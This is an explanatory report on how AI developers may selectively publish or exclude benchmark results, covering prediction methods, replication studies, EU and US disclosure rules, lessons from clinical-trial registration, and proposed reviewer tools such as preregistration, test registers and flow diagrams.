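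Zeng and Papailiopoulos's program, BenchPress, first stretches the percentage scale near 0 and 100, where a one-point difference means more. It then combines the overall average with the model's general level and the benchmark's difficulty, and adjusts the result using patterns in the other scores. To test it, they hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest. The median error was 4.6 points.

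They also predicted scores for 27 models using only data from before each model's release, plus a few of that model's own scores. The median error was 4.83 points with five known scores and 2.57 with ten. These figures understate the program's error because they count the known scores as perfect predictions. For a model with 25 scores, ten of them known, the median is the third-smallest error among the 15 real predictions.

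The median error can also be small even when the predictions for some models are badly wrong. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) tested a newer method on the same collection of scores, using a measure that gives large misses more weight. With 15 tests selected as inputs, the newer method's error was 0.91 standard deviations. An older method's error was 1.18, about as bad as guessing each test's average.

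Suppose BenchPress predicts that a model would have scored 70% on an unpublished test, and a rival published 74%. If the prediction errors follow a bell curve and their median size is 4.6 points, there is a 28% chance that the model would have matched or beaten the rival. Zeng and Papailiopoulos can identify the most trustworthy fifth of predictions, which have a median error of 1.83 points. With one of those predictions, the chance would be about 7%.

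Predictions of a missing score are less reliable when few other models have taken the test, when scores on it vary widely, or when no other test's scores correlate closely with it. They are also less reliable for models that have few published scores or are unlike any others in the data. Outsiders therefore have very little evidence for estimating a new kind of model's score on a new kind of test, which may be the score readers most want.

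Even an accurate low prediction is weak evidence that a developer hid a result, because the developer may never have run the test. The average model in the collection has no score on 102 of the 133 benchmarks, so anyone who looks for a low prediction among them will probably find one. If a model is predicted to trail its rival on 40% of the unpublished tests and trails it on 40% of the published ones, there is no sign of selection. The evidence is stronger if the developer published the same test for earlier models, most rivals still report it, and the predicted shortfall is much larger than the likely error.

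### When the published scores are themselves a selection

BenchPress learns from published scores, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos could check it only against published scores. If developers tend to publish their better results, its predictions for the missing ones may be too high. So even when BenchPress predicts an ordinary score for a missing result, the developer could still be hiding a bad one.

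*Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) measures how much this kind of selection could distort a ranking. It starts with known scores for 30 models, hides three-quarters of the scores, and checks how well the rest predict results on other tests. Even when it hides scores at random, the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings is only 0.17, where 1 would be perfect. The correlation falls to 0.11 when it keeps mostly high scores and to 0.07 when it keeps mostly low ones. Because the scores were hidden for the experiment, the results can't show how developers choose what to leave out.

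*Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) tries to correct for selective reporting with a standard method from economics, which estimates both the results and the chance that they are reported. The method needs something that affects whether researchers report a result but not the result itself, such as a journal's page limit. The study had no such information for its archive of machine-learning results, and eight of 13 attempts produced an implausible correlation of exactly 1 or −1. Among the others, one pair of image tests suggested that researchers reported unexpectedly good results, while translation tests suggested the opposite. The study presents these findings as a warning about the method, not as an estimate of selective reporting.

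If developers report scores selectively, their models might also do better on popular tests than on neglected ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models' estimated ability on nine benchmarks that leading developers had reported and ten that they had not. Models did better on the reported benchmarks by 0.12 units, a little over a fifth of the progress they typically make in a year. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences as large, so the study found no significant evidence that developers report scores strategically or train for particular tests. But a benchmark counted as reported if any of eight developers had ever published a score on it, so this comparison would probably miss a company that hid a few bad results on popular benchmarks.

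### Accurate scores can still be selective

Outsiders can check a published score by rerunning the test. Epoch AI did this for one model from each of eight developers on GPQA Diamond, the science test where Fable 5's refusals had a large effect.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
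| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overstatement is rare. The comparison rules out large exaggerations, but a developer could have added about four points to its score without producing a significant difference, because Epoch AI's scores have standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points. Six of the eight published scores were higher than Epoch AI's, though the average excess was small enough to be due to chance. The results also cover only one benchmark and one model per developer.

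Mistral hadn't published a GPQA score for its model, so Epoch AI used another evaluator's figure, which Mistral had endorsed. It was the lowest of the eight scores compared. The model was older than most of the others, so the low score is weak evidence of why Mistral left it out. Without the substitute, though, the comparison would have omitted the lowest-scoring model.

A developer can report scores accurately and still mislead readers by choosing which ones to publish. If it runs 20 tests and publishes only the ten on which its model beats a rival, an outsider who repeats those ten will confirm the scores but learn nothing about the other ten. For example, Epoch AI measured a GPQA score for Llama 4 Maverick close to the one Meta published, but that check could not have revealed the private versions Meta tested on Arena.

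### Evaluators that publish every result

Outsiders have less to estimate when an evaluator commits to publishing whatever it finds. Arena does this for models that are already public. Once it starts testing one, it won't pause or stop, and it publishes the score. A company that fears a bad result can't withdraw a public model halfway through, though it can withdraw an unreleased version.

A rule that an evaluator must publish every result it obtains works best when the evaluator also decides in advance which models and tests to include. Otherwise it can follow the rule and still avoid tests that it expects to embarrass a favoured company. The evaluator also needs to publish failed and incomplete runs, or results can go missing when a model crashes.

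When an independent evaluator publishes full results, outsiders can also check directly for selection. Suppose the evaluator runs 20 tests, and a developer's model beats its main rival on ten of them. The developer's announcement includes eight of the 20, and its model wins at least seven of those. If the developer had chosen the eight without regard to the results, this would happen only about 1% of the time. The developer may have an innocent explanation, such as having designed the model for the kind of work those tests measure. Either way, outsiders can see the scores on the other 12 tests and don't have to estimate them.

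## What disclosure rules require of developers

A law could make developers hand over the results that outsiders now have to estimate. The European Union comes closest, because developers who sign its code of practice send a regulator all their test results on certain serious risks. California requires only a public summary, New York will require one from January 2027, and US federal guidance on benchmarks is voluntary.

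The important questions about each rule are whether a developer must list every test it ran, whether it must report exclusions, who sees its disclosures, and what happens if they are false or incomplete.

### What the EU's regulator receives

The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models, and extra duties on those that offer the most capable models. A company can show that it meets these duties by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025). The code's safety and security chapter covers "systemic risks" and requires every signatory to assess four of them: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks and the manipulation of large populations.

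Signatories must send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report must include "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks", describe the tasks, the scoring and the methods used to draw out the model's abilities, and compare scores across versions of the model. A developer that ran three hacking tests therefore can't report only the most reassuring result. It can leave out an ordinary maths benchmark, and it is the first to judge which results are relevant.

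The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI does not explicitly require developers to list the items they excluded. A proper description of the tasks and scoring should still reveal many exclusions. Signatories must also make their evaluations reproducible, which is difficult if nobody knows which items counted toward the score. They must supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks.

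Random sampling stops a developer from sending only flattering transcripts, but five transcripts is a small sample. If 10% of attempts crashed, five random transcripts would include at least one crash only 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵), while 50 would do so more than 99% of the time. If the developer deleted the crashed attempts before sampling, neither sample would include any, and the Code doesn't specify whether deleted attempts belong in the pool.

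The choice of benchmarks can also reduce a developer's duties. Under the Code, a model can count as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one if, among other conditions, it scores no higher on any of the relevant lightweight benchmarks. The developer then doesn't need an independent outside evaluation or a public summary. Suppose a new model scores below the old one on four benchmarks and well above it on a fifth. It meets this condition only if the developer decides that the fifth isn't relevant. The developer has to justify the exemption in its Model Report, so the AI Office can ask about the missing test.

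The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except those that national security laws require. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, although a developer acting in good faith can send an interim version and deliver the rest up to 15 business days later. Developers must also publish a summary with high-level results, but only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They must keep detailed records of their evaluations for at least ten years after the model's release.

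The Code contains no fines, but Article 101 of the AI Act lets the Commission fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. One ground for a fine is supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information when the Commission formally requests it. To fine a provider over an incomplete Model Report that nobody had formally requested, the Commission would have to connect the report to one of the Act's other duties.

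The duties began in August 2025. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) from artificialintelligenceact.eu gives August 2, 2026 as the start of enforcement, which includes demands for information, access to models and recalls. Companies can decline to sign the Code, as Meta did in 2025, but must then show that they comply another way. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the benefit of signing as a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a signatory meets the Act's requirements. But the Code states that following it "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

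### Public summaries in California and New York

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. When these larger developers release a new model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They can include these summaries in a system card.

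Catastrophic risk here covers only single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Scores on coding, bias or ordinary refusals usually fall outside this definition.

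Even within that definition, developers don't have to list every test. They summarise the assessments they carried out under their own published safety framework. A developer that breaks its framework can face a penalty, so a promise to report every biology test would become enforceable. This creates a poor incentive, because a developer that promises less takes on less legal risk.

SB 53 is stricter about redactions. Developers may redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the unredacted version for five years. But a developer that never writes a test result into its summary apparently doesn't have to explain the omission, because it hasn't redacted anything.

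The ban on developers making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk could cover some of these omissions. If a developer drops dangerous hacking tasks that its model solved and reports the lower score, a court might find that score to be a misleading statement. If the developer publishes nothing about the test, there is no score to challenge, but its overall conclusion that the risk is low could still mislead readers if the missing result was evidence against it.

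A developer has a defence if its statement was reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith. That would probably protect an engineer's honest decision to drop tasks that looked broken. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and only large developers face the penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A California Assembly committee analysis shows that lawmakers added the good-faith defence and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million before the bill passed.

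An attorney general would struggle to discover an unreported test from a system card. Employees could know about the test, and SB 53 protects those who assess or manage the most serious safety risks if they report a violation. Developers also regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, but these are confidential and exempt from public-records requests.

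New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now has almost the same reporting rules. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* dates the governor's first signature to December 2025 and the final amendment to March 27, 2026. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027 (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026), so no developer has to comply yet.

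Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the transparency reports and safety frameworks required by New York and California identical. The requirements for the reports differ only in trivial wording. For the frameworks, New York asks developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, while California asks how they "approach" it, which might give New York slightly more to enforce. New York's maximum penalty for repeat violations is also higher, at $3 million.

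The original New York law would have done more to expose missing results. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), it required an annual independent audit and a published, redacted version of the auditor's report. An auditor could have compared a company's internal test records with its system card. The amendment removed the audit and the law's own protections for employees who report safety concerns.

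New York gave a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to write rules and consider further publication requirements. The office could use that power to require a list of tests or exclusions. Cooley finds no similar power in California's law. Congress could override both states' laws, and in March 2026 the White House was urging it to do so. Cooley advised companies to keep complying unless Congress or the courts act.

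### Federal guidance that nobody has to follow

The main federal text on benchmarks comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISI. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. The draft covers how to choose and run benchmarks and how to analyse and report the results. The practices are voluntary. Comments closed on March 31, and an international guide published in July still cited the first draft.

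*Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on NIST's draft. The network is a group of government AI institutes. The guide advises evaluators to define what they are measuring and acknowledge any aspects they exclude. This advice concerns the scope of a test, such as a science benchmark that omits chemistry, rather than individual items dropped from a score.

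The guide also recommends that evaluators who refine their procedure between runs record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. The procedure includes the choice of items, so an evaluator who followed this advice and dropped ten tasks after a trial run would record how far the score moved. But the Network wrote the guide for outside evaluators, not developers, and it doesn't cover tests of safeguards or experiments on how much a model helps people, which are among the most important results in a system card.

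CAISI has also published NIST AI 800-3, a statistical report that uses results from 22 models on three benchmarks to show how evaluators can measure uncertainty more precisely. That precision doesn't correct for biased exclusions.

More guidance is in development. Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) released a first draft of *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* in July. NIST opened a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) for comment on November 24. In Canada, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes reporting principles for all kinds of AI evaluation, not only automated ones.

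The White House has a separate testing framework, but outsiders can't answer any of the four questions about it. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that officials had finished the framework by August 3 without releasing the document, the metrics or a start date.

### When an omission could deceive customers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general US ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, which applies to AI companies too. Under its 1983 policy statement on deception, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision.

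Under the FTC's approach, a half-truth, meaning a claim that leaves out a fact buyers need to understand it, can be deceptive, but saying nothing about a subject usually isn't. The FTC made this distinction in a 1984 case against International Harvester, which had not properly warned farmers that hot fuel could spurt from its tractors. The agency found the company's silence unfair rather than deceptive. To be unfair, a practice must cause substantial harm that customers couldn't reasonably avoid and that other benefits don't outweigh.

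Suppose a developer drops coding tasks that its model failed and advertises the higher score. If buyers assume the score covers the whole benchmark, the advertisement is very close to a half-truth. The FTC would have a harder case if the developer instead ran a second coding benchmark, did badly and never mentioned it. The case would be easier if the developer also advertised the model as the best at coding, because the hidden result would contradict that claim. A footnote about the exclusion would help the developer, but it might not correct a misleading headline.

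In 2025 the FTC brought a case against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the detector had been developed for academic writing and was right only 53% of the time on general text. Workado settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The case resembles a dispute over selective testing because it concerned which kinds of text the advertised accuracy applied to.

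In 2026 the FTC began investigating Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest AI developers. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the agency had demanded documents about possible consumer-protection violations, including documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October, the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, 2026).

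The FTC has made no finding against either company as of early December 2026, and the reported demands don't mention benchmark exclusions. The inquiries are relevant because the FTC can obtain documents that readers of a system card never see. If a company told customers that its safeguards had passed its tests, investigators could look for tests that the safeguards had failed. A company that breaks the general ban for the first time is usually ordered to stop, and it faces fines if it violates the order.

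### What voluntary standards ask for

The idea of a model card predates these laws. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Mitchell, Wu, Zaldivar and colleagues proposed that a trained model come with a short document describing its intended uses and giving results separately for different groups of people, because an average can hide poor performance on one group.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposed a template that asked developers which datasets they had used for evaluation, why they had chosen them, and how they had prepared the data. The question about preparation covered exclusions, because it asked about any filtering and gave the example of dropping images without faces. But the proposal didn't provide for anyone to check the answers, and companies changed the template's contents while still calling their documents model cards.

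*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2025) is a more detailed standard for reporting tests of dangerous abilities, starting with chemical and biological risks. Under this standard, developers should explain why a test is relevant to a threat, how they built and scored it, which version of the model they tested, and how they tried to bring out its full ability. They should also report uncertainty, compare the model's performance with people's, and explain how the results led to their conclusion about risk. They should report the number of items tested and how those items relate to the full test set, which would give readers the denominator of the reported score.

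STREAM applies to the tests a developer reports, so a developer could describe four biology tests perfectly and leave out a fifth. The standard is much better suited to finding missing items within a test than to finding missing tests.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on what they disclose. Its 2025 edition, by Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, has 100 indicators worth one point each. Several concern whether the company reports tests of the model's capabilities, risks and safeguards, whether outsiders could reproduce those tests, and whether the company reports overlap between training and test data.

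The average total for 13 companies was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, although the indicators and some of the companies had changed. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. These totals are a poor measure of evaluation on its own, because they also cover training data, computing power, labour and how people use the models. A company can also earn a point for publishing a reproducible evaluation while keeping a worse result private, since the scorers can't see what it withheld.

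### The case for limited disclosure

Full publication can give attackers dangerous details and leak test questions into training data. The Network suggests keeping questions or answers private to reduce the risk of leaks. Developers may also want to protect their methods for improving a model's performance, or avoid revealing unannounced products.

The usual answer to all three objections is to disclose the details confidentially to a regulator or an outside evaluator. The EU's arrangement works this way, and the law protects information sent to the AI Office. Confidential disclosure addresses the objections fairly well if the recipient can keep the material secure. It also lets someone outside the company read the random transcripts, which a public summary would have to leave out.

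Confidential disclosure doesn't help customers or researchers unless the recipient acts on it. A regulator may lack the staff to check hundreds of results, and outsiders can't tell whether it has tried. The Code partly addresses this by requiring developers to give independent evaluators access to their models after release, including versions with the fewest safeguards. These evaluators can publish their findings, and a developer normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

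Even a developer that keeps the details secret can tell the public that it ran 12 biology tests and reported nine.

### The four answers compared

| Rule and status in December 2026 | Must developers list all tests? | Must they report exclusions? | Who sees the answers? | What follows from a false or incomplete statement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code: voluntary, with the AI Act enforceable since August 2026 | All results relevant to systemic risks | Not expressly, but they must describe tasks and scoring | The AI Office; the public sees a summary at most | Fines under the AI Act of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
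| California's SB 53: in force | No, only summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | No, but they must describe redactions | The public; a state agency for risks from internal use | Up to $1 million per violation if materially misleading, with a good-faith defence |
| New York's RAISE Act: from January 1, 2027 | As in California | As in California | The public; a state office for risks from internal use | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations, with the same defence |
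| NIST benchmark guidance: voluntary | No | No duty | Whoever the evaluator chooses | No penalty under the guidance |
| US consumer-protection law: in force, with FTC inquiries open | No | Only if leaving them out would mislead customers or unfairly harm them | The FTC, if it demands documents | Usually an order to stop, then fines for breaking it |

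## What reviewers could ask for

No rule yet requires AI developers to publish a list of every test they ran, but reviewers can ask for one. Such requests have the longest history in medicine, where researchers have found omissions mainly by comparing published results with earlier records.

### What earlier records revealed in medicine

A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it intends to use in its application. It must state in advance how it will analyse the data and then report the results using those methods. It also submits raw data, which the agency's statisticians use to check the analysis. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's files with medical journals for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants,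 involving 12,564 patients.

| FDA's judgement | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | n/a | 1 |
| Negative or questionable (36 trials) | 3 | 11 | 22 |

In the journals, 94% of the trials appeared to have positive results, but the FDA found positive results in 51%. The drugs also looked 32% more effective in the journals than in the FDA's data. In nine of the 11 trials that appeared as positive, the article left out the planned main result. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy of treatments* points out that readers could not have discovered such switches without the FDA's reviews.

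Robert Rosenthal, who had devised the file-drawer number, was on the team. The FDA's records let the team examine unpublished trials instead of guessing how many there were. Those trials showed an average effect of 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.37 for the published ones.

Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them. They also left out articles that covered several trials, so some of the "unpublished" trials may have appeared in a combined article. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four newer antidepressants. Journals had accurately reported seven of the 15 negative trials, compared with about a tenth for the older drugs, and had exaggerated the drugs' effect half as much. Governments and journals had introduced stricter registration rules in the meantime, but we can't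 conclude from 30 trials of one class of drug that the rules caused the improvement.

A trial can also mislead readers by changing which outcomes it reports. An outcome is a measurement used to judge a treatment, such as survival after a year. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared the outcomes in each article with those in the trial's original protocol or, if no protocol was public, its registry entry. They did not object to changes that the article declared, which are allowed under CONSORT, the main reporting standard for trials.

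The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added an average of 5.4 undeclared outcomes per trial. The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials with discrepancies. The journals published 23 of the letters. Two of the five published none, although CONSORT's website listed all five as supporters.

Editors at one journal replied that registry entries are often vague or out of date, and that planning outcomes in advance "is not an altar at which to worship". The first complaint has some merit, since only 29 trials had a public protocol. The editors also argued that the discrepancies they had checked did not change how readers should interpret the articles. COMPare doesn't show whether they were right, because it counted discrepancies without measuring their effect on each trial's conclusion.

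*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined how results changed after registration became normal, using 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none registered in advance, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, all registered in advance, only two (8%) did. Twelve of those 25 found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure, so researchers free to choose their main outcome afterwards could often have reported a success.

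The main weakness of this comparison is that other things changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care improved, which makes it harder to show that a new treatment helps, and the institute became more involved in designing trials. Kaplan and Irvin say they can't show that registration caused the decline. Trials of exercise after knee replacement raise a similar problem. *Registration and reporting characteristics of trials investigating exercise therapy following total knee arthroplasty* found smaller effects in trials registered in advance, but those trials were also better in other ways, so careful researchers may be more likely to register.

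The antidepressant study is the strongest evidence of the three because the FDA's files contained the missing results. A reviewer of AI tests would need a similar record of what was left out, and could ask for it in several forms.

### A plan dated before testing

An evaluation plan lists the tests a developer will run, the model version, the number of attempts, and the rules for excluding items. If the developer dates the plan and stores it where they can't alter it, a reviewer can compare it with the system card to find planned tests missing from the card and exclusion rules the developer wrote after seeing the results.

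*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, already asks for part of this. It asks developers to say which results would have changed their conclusion about a model's risk. For full credit, they must also say whether they recorded beforehand how they would interpret the results, either publicly or with a credible third party.

Writing a plan takes time. *Reproducibility* (2025) reports that researchers in other fields have found that preregistration can add stress and lengthen projects, although they still recommend it overall, and that venues for AI research do not require preregistration.

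An AI developer can easily defeat the purpose of a plan by running a benchmark in an afternoon, looking at the score and then writing the plan. A drug company can't do this because it can't know how a trial will end before it treats the patients. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) suggests a way to prevent this in research that uses language models to label data. The researcher fixes the whole procedure, names the kinds of model that will qualify, and runs the final analysis on the first qualifying model released afterwards, so nobody can tune the procedure to that model in advance.

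They tested the idea on two questions with known answers: how many scientific peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, which should be none, and how often people eat less on the second of two ordinary days, which should be half the time. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 14 existing models and recorded which ones produced a false finding, meaning a result at least three percentage points above the right answer. In March 2026 they registered their plan and waited for a qualifying model. The first was Grok 4.20. Of the seven combinations that had produced a false finding on the previous model, six did not produce one on Grok 4.20. Across all 20 models they tested, about 73% of false findings did not carry over to the next model.

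These figures may overstate how well the method works. Three points is a small error, and a conventional test would have required nine points on the food question. Some of the false findings may therefore have been chance errors that would have disappeared anyway, just as some of a model's failures disappear when a developer runs it again. The main registered result is also based on only seven cases.

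A developer could borrow the method by filing a plan for its next model before training ends. It could still get an idea of the results by testing snapshots saved during training, so it should list in the plan any snapshots it has already tested. The template that Thomas and colleagues provide has a useful section on exclusions, where researchers define an invalid answer, state whether they will retry it, and set the rate of invalid answers at which they will abandon the model. A developer that filled in this section would have to decide how to handle crashed runs before seeing the score.

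Some small projects already work this way. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), which describes a system for generating personalised content, fixed its test data, scoring rules and stopping rules before the formal test. It also limited how often the system could be modified and kept every failed attempt. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), a study of how evaluation rules alter rankings, logged 147 amendments to its own plan and kept all its negative results. A plan can remain usable after many changes, but checking 147 of them would take a reviewer a long time.

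A reviewer should reject an evaluation plan that doesn't name the tests, because almost any system card would satisfy a plan as vague as "We will evaluate cybersecurity with suitable benchmarks."

### A register of every test and version

A developer can follow its plan exactly and still run other tests, so reviewers could ask for a register of every test it ran, with the date, the model version and whether a result exists. The developer could keep the scores private.

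The register would reveal unreported tests and hidden versions. It would also show how many versions were tried, which is unknown in Yang and Chen's sensitivity curve.

Software can write the register's entries automatically, so the main difficulty is deciding which tests to include. A developer that tests a model snapshot every few hours would add thousands of entries, too many for anyone to read. A workable rule might be to list every test of a version that the company considered releasing. Code names and delayed publication could protect unannounced products.

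Staff could still run a test outside the logging system and log it only if the result is good. The FDA's rule has a similar limit, because it covers only the trials a company intends to use in its application. Random checks of computing records might catch a large unlisted test, but probably not a multiple-choice test that takes ten minutes.

None of the AI companies discussed so far publishes such a register, although companies that follow the EU's code must give a regulator all their results on certain serious risks. The nearest public equivalent is *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), which collects more than 100,000 previously reported results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers usually have no second score to compare. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores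 differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half the cases.

Evaluation Cards can show that a model has no published score on a popular benchmark, but not whether the developer ran it. The project leaves decisions made before and during a test to preregistration systems, because published documents seldom record them.

### Following 400 items from start to finish

CONSORT calls for a diagram that follows a trial's patients from recruitment to the final analysis and gives the number lost at each step and the reason. STARD-AI, published in 2025 for studies of AI systems that diagnose disease, extends an older standard that also calls for a flow diagram. Among the heart trials Kaplan and Irvin examined, the share of articles with such a diagram rose from 17% before 2000 to 56% afterwards.

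The same diagram works for a benchmark. Suppose a developer tests whether its model refuses 400 harmful requests. Its system card says that the model refused 97.5% of 360 requests, and that the developer left out 12 duplicates, eight requests that needed a missing tool and ten runs that crashed. A reviewer puts these figures into a diagram:

```
400 requests in the test
 |
 |--- 12 duplicates, removed before testing
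 v
388 different requests
 |
 |---  8 not run because the server lacked a tool
 v
380 requests run
 |
 |--- 10 crashed before the model replied
 v
370 replies
 |
 |--- 10 missing, NO REASON GIVEN
 v
360 requests counted
      351 refused (97.5%)
        9 complied with (2.5%)
```

The developer's three reasons account for only 30 of the 40 missing requests. When the reviewer asks about the other ten, the developer explains that its staff read the model's replies and decided those requests were too ambiguous to count. The model had complied with nine of them and refused one. Restoring the ten brings the model's refusals to 352 of 370 requests, or 95.1%, and raises its compliance rate on harmful requests from 2.5% to 4.9%.

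The staff may have been right about the ten requests, since some might have been harmless and complying with those would have been correct. But the decision changed the failure rate by a factor of nearly two, and readers of the system card did not know about it.

A developer with good logs could draw this diagram in an hour. The developer could also hide the ten requests by saying the test had 390 from the start, or by reporting "20 technical problems" instead of ten crashes. So the number at the top should match the dated plan or the published size of the benchmark, and each reason for exclusion should be specific enough for someone else to apply.

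Some developers give the same information in words. Anthropic's note on the Legal Agent Benchmark gave the total, the number of tasks removed, the reason and the timing. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) includes a checklist modelled on CONSORT's. The checklist is for researchers, so it does not bind a company that publishes a system card.

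### Results for each item

The diagram depends on totals that the developer supplies. A reviewer who has the result for each item can calculate those totals independently. For the invented test, the file would have 400 rows, each with a code number, the outcome of every attempt and the reason for any exclusion. The reviewer could then see that ten requests had replies but no counted result.

Item-level results also show whether two models fail the same items, which a reviewer needs to know when exclusions could affect which model scores higher. These results have made large audits of public benchmarks possible. For example, Yang and Chen could study the Open LLM Leaderboard because researchers had access to the results of 395 models on each of 28,659 questions.

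A file of code numbers and outcomes reveals no test questions or dangerous material. But it doesn't show whether an excluded item was broken, so a trusted evaluator would have to read the excluded items in private.

The file is only as reliable as the logs behind it. For example, a developer could overwrite a failed attempt with a later success. The developer could make this harder by giving a third party a digital fingerprint of the raw logs on the day of the test, because logs changed after that would no longer match the fingerprint.

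Released files may still be unusable. Baltes and colleagues cite a check of 85 research papers about language models in software engineering, 18 of which used OpenAI's models and supplied their materials. Only five of those 18 had materials complete enough to run, and the checkers could not fully reproduce the results of any of the five. The guidelines therefore also ask for session traces, which record what a model received and did during a test.

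### Other scores from the same results

A reviewer can ask the developer to count every missing item as a failure and report that score beside the usual one. It is the lowest score the model could have received on the full set, which readers could otherwise calculate from the number of missing items.

Missing items should count against the developer's claim. If the developer claims that its model refuses harmful requests, a missing request should be scored as if the model complied. If it claims that the model is too weak at hacking to be dangerous, a missing challenge should be scored as solved. Always marking missing items as "wrong" would make a hacking test look more reassuring, because the model would appear less capable.

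Developers and testers sometimes do this already, as Anthropic did on SWE-bench for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Vals AI did for Claude Fable 5's refusals. But a developer can easily meet the demand without being very candid, by applying it only to the exclusions it admits. In the invented test, it could report 351 refusals out of 378 different requests, or 92.9%, without mentioning the ten ambiguous ones.

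A more thorough approach is to publish the score under every reasonable combination of exclusion rules, which psychologists call a multiverse analysis. The invented developer chose how to handle requests it could not run, runs that crashed, and requests it found ambiguous. With two options for each, the same results produce eight scores.

| Treatment of missing requests | Ambiguous requests dropped | Ambiguous requests kept |
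|---|---|---|
| Drop those not run and those that crashed | 97.5% | 95.1% |
| Count only those not run as failures | 95.4% | 93.1% |
| Count only those that crashed as failures | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| Count both as failures | 92.9% | 90.7% |

The published score was the highest of the eight. This alone does not show that the developer chose it for being the highest, since each exclusion also has an ordinary explanation. But the table shows that the score depends heavily on those exclusions. If another model had scored 94% under the strictest rules, the invented model's 97.5% would not be evidence that it was safer.

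Some of the eight scores are better estimates than others, and their average has no special meaning. Counting all the crashes as failures is probably too harsh if the server caused them. The table is useful for finding which decision deserves attention. Here it is how to treat the ten ambiguous requests, because they lower the score by more than two points in every row.

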